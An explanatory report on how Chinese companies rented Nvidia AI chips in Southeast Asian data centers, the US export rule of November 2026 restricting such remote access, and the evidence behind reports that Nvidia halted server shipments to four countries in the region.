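# Chinese Rental of Nvidia Computing Power in Southeast Asia and Nvidia's November 2026 Shipment Halt

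## How a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia chips abroad

On November 26, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for AI chips, had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with those chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. A new US export rule (the "November rule") had taken effect on November 19. Among other things, it restricts data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and most reports attributed the shipment halt to that aim. How good is the evidence for this explanation, and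 how much of the region's data center capacity was serving Chinese customers?

Both questions concern the rental of Nvidia chips abroad to Chinese companies, which most lawyers considered legal until that month. A Chinese company that needed a US license to buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia without one.

### From the chip to the renter

Nvidia designs its chips and has them made in Taiwan. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then mounts several of them, often eight, in one machine with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The shipment halt applied to finished servers going out to buyers.

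The usual buyer is a cloud company, which rents computing power to others. Some cloud companies are giants such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, called hyperscalers. Others are neoclouds, smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. A cloud company can build its own data center for its servers or lease space, power and cooling from a colocation operator, which often owns none of the machines in the building. The customer rents the chips by the hour or on a contract of several years and uses them over a network.

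The owner of the building, the owner of the chips and their user can be in three different countries. Suppose a Malaysian company owns a building in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A neocloud headquartered in Singapore leases one hall there and buys 125 servers containing 1,000 Nvidia chips for it. An AI developer in Shanghai signs a three-year contract to use all 1,000. Its engineers upload their training data from Shanghai, run the training remotely and download the finished model some weeks later. The chips never enter China, and the Shanghai company owns none of the hardware.

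Estimates of Chinese capacity in the region therefore depend on the method of counting. A count by building owner would classify the Johor hall as Malaysian, a count by leaseholder as Singaporean, and a count by end user as Chinese, and all three would be correct. Real arrangements can also involve fewer or more companies than this one. A Chinese company might lease the hall itself and rent only the servers, or a reseller might operate between the neocloud and the user.

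For most purposes, the Shanghai developer loses little by renting. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) judges remote access more than sufficient for training frontier models, analyzing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. Tan's exceptions are uses that need the chip on site, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions.

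### Why renting needed no license

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination or recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its regulations also cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, a "transfer" between two parties inside one foreign country, and chips that foreign factories make with US technology. A server shipped from a plant in Taiwan to a buyer in Johor can therefore need a US license even though it never passes through the United States.

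Since October 2022, BIS has required a license to send advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, explains that existing controls already required a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were delivered. If the Shanghai developer had set up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy the 125 servers, the seller would still have needed a license.

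All of these controls applied to the movement of physical chips or a change in who held them, and renting involved neither. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS similarly considered that a US company was not exporting a program by letting foreigners use it on the company's server, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

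In the Johor example, all three transactions could in practice go ahead without a license. The sale of the servers was an export to Malaysia for a Singaporean buyer, and BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for such exports. The lease of the hall was a property deal. The contract with Shanghai was for a service, which was not an export under the 2009 opinion.

In May 2025, however, BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers with military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes. The legality of ordinary rentals is also now open to some dispute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the text of the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about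 the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Tan, writing six months before the rule, called the rentals "perfectly legal". Tan's reading seems the better one for an ordinary commercial rental, because BIS itself wrote both opinions the cloud companies relied on.

BIS could have acted sooner without a new law, because when it licenses the export of chips to a foreign data center, it can attach conditions on who may use them. Tan notes that it had historically not used this power against cloud rentals. In January 2026 it did so narrowly, in a Federal Register rule on licenses for certain chips going to China itself. The rule required the recipient to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. It did not affect the chips in Johor, which had arrived without a license to which BIS could attach a condition.

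Chinese companies could also rent from data centers inside the United States, because selling chips to a US company for domestic use is not an export. Tan thinks this probably happened but finds much less information about it. He suggests that Chinese companies preferred other countries because US agencies have more power to collect intelligence within US borders.

### Earlier attempts to control rentals

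In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report certain large AI training runs by foreigners. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal. Even if finalized, it would not have applied to much of the business in Southeast Asia, because it covered only US providers and their foreign resellers, and the Singaporean neocloud in the example is neither.

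The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close US allies could have imported freely, while existing restrictions on China would have remained. Countries in the middle tier, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, would have faced limits on the total computing power they could import. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gave May 15, 2025 as the compliance date for most of the rule. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, and according to Morrison Foerster, the delay left exporters unsure for a year and a half which provisions still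 applied. Tan writes that the rule took only "limited steps" on rentals.

Congress meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to a controlled chip as it regulates a shipment, whether the chip is in Johor or in Virginia. The bill would not require BIS to write regulations, but if BIS did, cloud companies would have to check that their customers and end users were unrestricted or had a license. Companies that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties. A first version passed the House in 2024 as part of a package of China legislation but stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House in January 2026.

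The bill's supporters think it illogical to forbid the sale of a chip but allow the sale of its output. Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Another argument for the bill is that China has less reason to make concessions for US chips while its companies can rent better ones elsewhere.

Tan also sets out the case against a cutoff. Chinese companies that rent from US cloud providers may expose some of their work to US intelligence agencies. The threat of a cutoff works only once, so using it early for a modest gain would waste it. China could also respond by restricting rare earths, as it did when the United States widened its export controls in 2025. To enforce a cutoff, cloud companies would have to detect shell companies, disguised internet addresses and training runs split among several data centers, and some operators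 might find it simpler to buy Chinese chips. Tan concedes that Chinese suppliers had few AI chips to spare for export, which weakens that last objection in the near term.

In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy" (Prokerala, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

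The status of the Remote Access Security Act in early December 2026 is less clear. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing a December 3 Politico report, states that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported including several chip bills in the year-end defense package. It does not name the bills, so the act may or may not have been among them. The package was still unfinished a few days later, when Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass the export-control measures in the defense bill.

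BIS issued the November rule under its existing powers over chip shipments, without waiting for Congress. In the announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. BIS described the rule as a way to align the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipment.

### Why the business grew in Southeast Asia

Singapore has long been the region's hub for undersea cables, finance and corporate headquarters, but it has little land and not much spare electricity. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 only on a limited scale. Johor, across a strait about a kilometer wide, has cheaper land and more available power, and the Indonesian island of Batam is a short ferry ride away. An operator could build in either place and still reach Singapore's networks within a few milliseconds.

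Export law also helped. From late 2023, chip exports to Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed a US license, while exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia generally did not unless the buyer was Chinese. The latter four countries were also open to both American and Chinese business. Tan puts US hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. Tan also cites projections that the region's data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030 and that its colocation business will grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

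Tan adds that much of the new computing power will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it on contracts of five to seven years. The article gives no figure for their share, and the available sources measure computing power in two different units.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

The data center industry measures a building's capacity by the electrical power it can supply, in megawatts (millions of watts). The figure may cover only the power available to the computers or also include cooling and other overheads, and it doesn't show what the computers do. A Chinese tenant with 50 megawatts could be training AI models, streaming video or keeping an online shop's records on machines without any advanced Nvidia chips.

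Estimates of AI computing power more often use the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's peak computing speed relative to the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The later B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast, so 1,000 B200s count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents. Peak speed is a rough guide to how quickly a training run goes, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips.

Converting between the two units requires an assumption about the hardware. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a megawatt used only for these servers would run about 780 H100s. The B200 version draws about 14.3 kilowatts, so the same megawatt would run about 560 B200s, or nearly 1,300 H100-equivalents. The AI computing power a building gets from each megawatt therefore depends on how new its servers are and how many of them hold AI chips.

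## What the US rule of November 2026 says

Press reports use three different dates for the November rule. BIS dated its press release November 15, a Sunday, and filed the text for public inspection on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It is an "interim final rule", which an agency puts into force before taking public comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the document is 132 pages long and that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to skip the usual notice and comment.

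Two parts of the rule bear on the shipment halt. The remote-access control requires a license when a data center anywhere supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The country license requirement covers advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is a US company. Descriptions of the rule as a measure against Chinese rentals fit only the remote-access control. (Other provisions make it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made abroad.)

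### The remote-access control

A company now needs a license from BIS to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip, or a server containing one, if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies access to a significant volume of computing power. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export. That would have reversed its opinions of 2009 and 2014, and it is what the Remote Access Security Act would allow. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it.

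"Chinese" is shorthand here for all the companies the control covers, which are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any country of Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary of the AI Diffusion Rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of these countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is the only one with a large AI industry. The control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data center in Norway with a large Chinese customer falls under it just as one in Johor does. Johnson misreads the control as a restriction on data centers located in the listed countries.

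In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so a server maker can't protect itself by not asking who will use its machines. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and those customers' indirect owners. The control also covers indirect access, including through a reseller between the data center and the Chinese user.

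Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's summary equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, which is the same TPP per chip.

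An installation at the threshold is small by industry standards. The 760 H100s would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw just under a megawatt, and the B200s would draw about 0.6 megawatts. The hall in the Johor example, with 1,000 chips, exceeds the threshold with either model.

An operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing power among several buildings, because the control adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system. The rule is less clear on whether an operator must also add up the computing power of its Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If customers are counted together, ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the limit.

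The control can also cover chips already installed abroad. US export regulations treat a change in how an item is used within a foreign country as a transfer, even if its owner stays the same. A data center that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will therefore need a license, even if it was not a party to the original export. Foreign-made products are normally exempt from US export rules if US parts make up only a small share of their value, but BIS removed that exemption for this control.

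Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. BIS says an operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty therefore threatens the operator's supply of new chips, which is very important to a cloud company that wants to grow.

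BIS will decide on license applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it says they do not pose the same security threat. This exemption could be large, because some of the biggest Chinese renters are also big users of recommender systems. Whether it applies depends on what the customer runs on the chips, and as Tan points out, cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor this.

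The control appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a sale from Dell to a cloud company in Virginia is none of these. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

### The country license requirement

Since November 19, a company has also needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. The requirement applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS wrote that it imposed the requirement because the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

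The requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore keep receiving servers without a license, while Malaysian or Japanese competitors there need one. The exemption gives US cloud companies a considerable advantage in the region.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is even roughly right, diversion was happening on a very large scale and BIS had good reason to act against it. The estimate does not by itself show how much passed through the five listed countries, and it covers hardware inside China, not rentals abroad.

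BIS could still use the country license requirement to restrict rentals, because each license it grants for Southeast Asia can now include conditions on who may use the chips. These conditions could cover Chinese customers well below the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS does not give this as a reason for the requirement, but the officials who wrote a rule about remote access are unlikely to have overlooked it.

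The rule gives little protection to orders in progress. Servers already on their way on November 19 have a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions, which ends on December 21 according to AIAIAI.FYI. Johnson reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain licenses, but BIS grants the 90 days to data centers that were already serving Chinese customers. A server for a Malaysian buyer that was still in the factory on November 19 apparently has no grace period.

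### Three orders for Johor

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 125 servers containing a total of 1,000 B200s from Dell for a data hall in Johor, and all of its customers are Malaysian banks and universities. The remote-access control does not apply, because no Chinese company will use the chips. Dell still needs a license, because the servers are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not a US company. Dell could have shipped the same order without a license on November 18.

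If the same company rents all 1,000 chips to ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, for training language models, both parts of the rule apply. The chips total about 36 million TPP, three times the threshold. Both parts would still apply if ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary signed the contract, because the ultimate parent would still be in Beijing. If ByteDance used the chips only to choose videos for TikTok's users, the remote-access control would not apply because recommender systems are exempt, but Dell would still need a license to ship to Malaysia. The same would be true if ByteDance rented only 300 of the chips and the data center had no other Chinese customers.

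If a US cloud company orders servers from Dell for its own hall in Johor and rents them to ByteDance, Dell needs a license. The US company is exempt from the country license requirement, but the remote-access control has no exemption for US companies. The order would need no license if the US company had no Chinese customer for the servers.

| Order of 1,000 B200s for Johor | Country license requirement | Remote-access control |
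| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysian cloud company, no Chinese customers | License needed | Does not apply |
| Malaysian cloud company, renting to ByteDance for AI training | License needed | License needed |
| US cloud company, renting to ByteDance for AI training | Exempt, with reporting | License needed |

The order without any Chinese renter matters most for interpreting the shipment halt. Nvidia's partners could not lawfully ship new orders to most buyers in the four countries without a license, so the license requirement could explain the halt even without Chinese rentals. The location of the halt also supports this explanation. The reported halt covers every country on BIS's list except Brazil, whereas the remote-access control applies wherever Chinese companies rent. Tan mentions a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, another Chinese internet company, access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese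 cloud provider, yet Japan appears neither on BIS's list nor in the reports of the halt.

This evidence is limited because Southeast Asia was a center of Chinese rentals, so a company worried mainly about the remote-access control might also have halted shipments there first. The country license requirement exempts US companies, so if Nvidia also stopped deliveries to US hyperscalers in Johor, the requirement would not explain why.

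### The government's reasons

In the press release, BIS mentions only one of the rule's two aims, preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The release does not mention diversion or the five countries, so a reader who relied on it would naturally have assumed that the whole rule targeted rentals.

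In the rule, BIS writes that it wants to undermine the ability of companies from the listed countries to train advanced AI models with US chips. It calls these "Super Intelligence" models, the term that an executive order now requires instead of "artificial intelligence". The dangers BIS names include better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, attacks on computer systems, theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

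The threshold fits this aim only loosely. Tan judges that 2,300 chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. BIS set its limit at about a seventh of that number. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, which impressed many researchers in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a variant of the H100. A cluster of 760 such chips could do that in about five months. The threshold therefore seems too low for a rule aimed only at frontier training, but less so for one also meant to cover running advanced models, a purpose BIS mentions as well.

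BIS also warned governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. This gives Malaysia and its neighbors their own reason to police Chinese rentals. BIS also threatens foreign companies that take part in evasion with temporary bans on receiving US goods and placement on the Entity List, a blacklist for US exports.

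Washington was planning the rule before the affair around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, though *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that affair. Huang had resigned days earlier after reports about his personal conduct and his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a chip buyer under scrutiny in Washington. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the plan in August 2026 and said that industry might see a draft as soon as September. On November 12, two unnamed people told The Information for *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the rule would stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in other countries.

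The scandal may well have affected the timing, but an effort to restrict remote access had begun months earlier. The origin of the country license requirement is less clear, though Tom's Hardware called the August plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule", which suggests that officials were already considering limits by country.

### Arguments for and against controlling rentals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls", and consistency is the main argument in its favor. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips in its work on automated targeting. But the United States no longer simply bans sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved to case-by-case review, under certain conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200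 qualifies for this review, but exports to China of the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, still face a presumption of denial.

Consistency is therefore a good reason to control the rental of B200s, but a weaker reason to control the rental of H200s. BIS reviews the rental of a B200 in Johor case by case, which on paper is still less strict than its standard for shipping one to Shanghai. One defense is that an operator can cut off a renter at any time, while nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai.

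Supporters also hope that control over rentals would restore some of Washington's bargaining power. According to Tan, the Trump administration secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending some of its export controls, but this leverage is fading. Beijing has pushed Chinese technology companies toward domestic chips and shown little enthusiasm for the offer of H200s. The November rule somewhat weakens the objection that Washington can threaten a cutoff only once, because case-by-case licensing lets BIS approve some rentals and refuse others as negotiations proceed. This would work only if BIS actually granted some licenses.

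The dispute is also commercial. Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to US technology. Advocates of controls respond that it helps Chinese developers match US models, possibly at lower cost, and then take customers from the US companies that spent billions on the original research. Both effects could be real. Nvidia earns money from chips in Johor regardless of who rents them, while US model developers have to compete with the renters.

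The loss of intelligence is a more serious objection for rentals from US cloud providers than for rentals from foreign ones. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information about foreigners abroad from US providers, although Tan considers the value of that information an open question. The government has much less opportunity to collect information from a Singaporean neocloud, so it loses less if ByteDance stops renting there. If Chinese companies move to data centers inside the United States, which the rule appears to allow, American agencies could see more than before.

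There is a recent precedent for retaliation. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. On October 9, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the settlement reached after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its new controls. The US suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, a week before BIS filed the November rule.

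Tan calls the truce a tactical pause and notes that China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the US defense industry depends. China's response to the Affiliates Rule is an imperfect precedent, because China was also responding to heavy US tariffs. But cutting off leading Chinese AI companies from their best chips is arguably a bigger provocation than the Affiliates Rule, so the risk of retaliation seems real.

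Opponents fear that if data centers turn to Chinese chips, Southeast Asian countries might also adopt Chinese technical standards and data rules. The shortage of Chinese chips for export reduces this risk less in the long run, because a data center lasts for decades and the controls give China another reason to expand production. The country license requirement probably adds more to the risk than the remote-access control does. An operator can avoid the remote-access control by turning away Chinese customers, but a Malaysian company with no such customers still has to wait for a license for every Nvidia server it orders.

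A more basic question is whether the rentals are large enough to matter. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, as a renter far below the scale of frontier training. That description of INF Tech is reasonable, but the company is a poor guide to the wider market, since Tencent's deal in Japan involved more than six times as many chips.

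The most practical objection may be the burden of checking customers. Tan reports that assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that enforcing hardware controls already strained BIS's resources. Most of the work will therefore fall to companies, which must trace their customers' owners and, where a customer relies on the exemption for recommender systems, establish what it runs. Tan proposed concentrating on blacklisted companies and their affiliates, and auditing a renter only when it exceeds a certain amount of computing power. BIS adopted a threshold that spares operators with only a few small Chinese customers, but it applies the control to every company headquartered in China.

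Suppliers have to make similar judgments, because a server maker or chip company also needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* on November 17, two days before the rule took effect, that Nvidia had warned customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

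## What the reports of the halt said and what they rested on

The Financial Times based its November 26 report of the shipment halt on three unnamed people familiar with the matter. It relayed the message that Dell and Supermicro had given to buyers and said Nvidia and its partners were still working through the compliance requirements of the November rule.

Reuters summarized the article within hours, and The Straits Times printed the summary the same day. The summary mentions no written instruction and doesn't give a buyer's name, the number of servers or the date of Nvidia's instruction. Reuters contacted Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro outside business hours and got no immediate response. Faisal (2026) writes in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* that Nvidia declined to comment. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia replied later in the day or only to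 the Financial Times. In both, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the story.

### How other outlets repeated it

The many outlets that reported the news that day were repeating one Financial Times article. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reprints the Reuters text with small changes. The French agency AFP, whose version ran as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), also credited the Financial Times. So did Bloomberg, in an item that Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) links to. None of these versions adds its own source, so the number of articles doesn't show how well established the halt is.

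The outlets differed more in how they explained the halt. Reuters described the November rule as part of an effort to close "routes that Chinese firms are believed to use to obtain advanced AI chips". The National wrote in the summary under the headline of *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) that the controls "aim to stop Chinese access to AI technology". The headline of Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026) refers to a "US Crackdown On China's Chip Access". AFP instead opened by saying that Washington had tightened its controls "in the wake of an espionage scandal".

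Most of this wording covers more than rental. A Chinese company could "obtain" a chip by smuggling it, buying it through a front company or renting it, and "access" is just as vague. Inquisitr came closest to describing rental, because it included data centers among the routes. Readers who thought the halt was about rentals were probably combining these phrases with earlier coverage of the rule. For instance, on November 17, more than a week before the halt, CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) described the rule as a move to close "a loophole used by Chinese firms".

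### Nvidia's chief executive and the ten days after the report

Nvidia does not appear to have publicly confirmed, denied or lifted the halt by December 5. The company was dealing with a much larger scandal at the time. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him eleven days later under pressure from President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Jensen Huang told senators that he does not believe she is an intelligence asset, and Beijing has called the allegations baseless.

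| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns |
| November 15–16 | BIS announces the November rule and files its text |
| November 19 | The rule takes effect |
| November 23 | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang |
| November 24 | CNA reports that Malaysia is advising data centers to cut ties with Megaspeed and six other companies |
| November 26 | The Financial Times reports the shipment halt |
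| December 1 | House members question Huang in private for nearly 12 hours |
| December 3 | Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee |
| December 5 | EconoTimes reports that two House committees have released the record of the December 1 interview |

Press coverage of the Senate hearing concentrated on smuggling and Huang's private life, although the hearing was an obvious occasion to ask about the halt. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the chairman, Tim Scott, opened by complaining that advanced chips were going to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were "remotely accessing advanced American chips" in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also lists intermediaries in Southeast Asia and remote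 access as separate worries among lawmakers. So Congress was pressing Nvidia about rentals as well as smuggling, and Scott named three of the four countries in the halt.

Huang's own statements dealt mainly with smuggling. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he blamed a supply chain in which the culprit was "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), announced two new posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. It also described Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia built to help detect smuggled chips. On policy, Huang wrote that the government decides and that Nvidia's job is "to comply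 fully". He was making a general point, but it is consistent with the explanation that Nvidia stopped shipments because a new rule required licenses.

A Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told Nvidia, according to Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify before the same Senate committee on December 10. The 253-page record of Huang's House interview includes 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to the committees' count in EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

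All this gave Nvidia a good reason to be cautious in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, points out that the halt became public in the same week as Huang's reinstatement. A company in that position might well stop a doubtful shipment it would have let through a year earlier. But the scandal does not explain why the halt covered Thailand and Indonesia, because Megaspeed was a Singapore company and the government advising data centers about Megaspeed was Malaysia's.

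### Three separate claims

The coverage tends to merge three claims: that shipments stopped, that the November rule caused this, and that the target was Chinese rental.

Shipments very likely stopped. Three people told a careful newspaper something specific, and many buyers in four countries could have contradicted it. Nvidia's silence also slightly supports the report, since AI shares were falling and the company had good reason to correct a false story about lost deliveries, though its lawyers may have wanted it to say as little as possible while Congress was investigating. A halt would also be consistent with the law, because from November 19 most new orders for the four countries needed a license, and a week is very little time to get one.

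Nvidia's role is harder to explain. Dell and Supermicro ship the finished servers, so they need licenses themselves and should have stopped shipping without being told. Nvidia may have been protecting itself, because the rule can also make a chip supplier liable for what it knows about the final use. Nvidia also decides how many chips each server maker gets, so its partners have a strong incentive to follow its instructions. Alternatively, the server makers may have found it convenient to tell angry customers that the decision was Nvidia's.

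The evidence that the rule caused the halt is almost as good. The Financial Times connected the halt to compliance with the new controls and reported it a week after they took effect. The choice of countries is further evidence. Before the rule, Nvidia had concentrated its customer checks on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. The reported halt left out Japan and added Thailand and Indonesia, both on BIS's new list. If Nvidia had acted on its own suspicions, the countries in the halt would probably have matched those in its earlier checks more closely.

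The claim that Nvidia halted shipments because of Chinese rentals is inferred from the rule's stated purpose, not from any reported statement by Nvidia. The reasoning is that Washington wrote the rule to stop those rentals and Nvidia halted shipments because of the rule. But the rule had more than one purpose, since BIS justified the country license requirement by the risk of diversion. Nvidia could also comply with the rule without sharing any of its aims. Huang testified that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, which hardly suggests that Nvidia wanted to withdraw from Southeast Asia.

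It is still reasonable to think rentals played a part. Nvidia warned customers about Chinese clients in mid-November, so it had the issue in mind before the rule took effect. The remote-access control also calls for suppliers to check their buyers' customers, and a supplier that had not yet done so might sensibly stop all deliveries until it had. However, the same reasoning would apply in Japan, where Tencent was a large renter.

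### Fear of diversion

The main alternative to the rental explanation is that Nvidia and the US government were worried about chips physically moving to China. Both had had reasons to worry about this for years. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that in March 2025 Singapore was investigating whether Dell and Supermicro servers sent to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China. The Financial Times named the same two server makers in its report of the halt.

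A year later, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder and two other people over an alleged scheme to move about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*, the scheme allegedly routed hardware from Taiwan through a Southeast Asian company that served as a front. On paper, such a sale looks like any other order from the region, which helps explain why BIS might want to require licenses for all of them.

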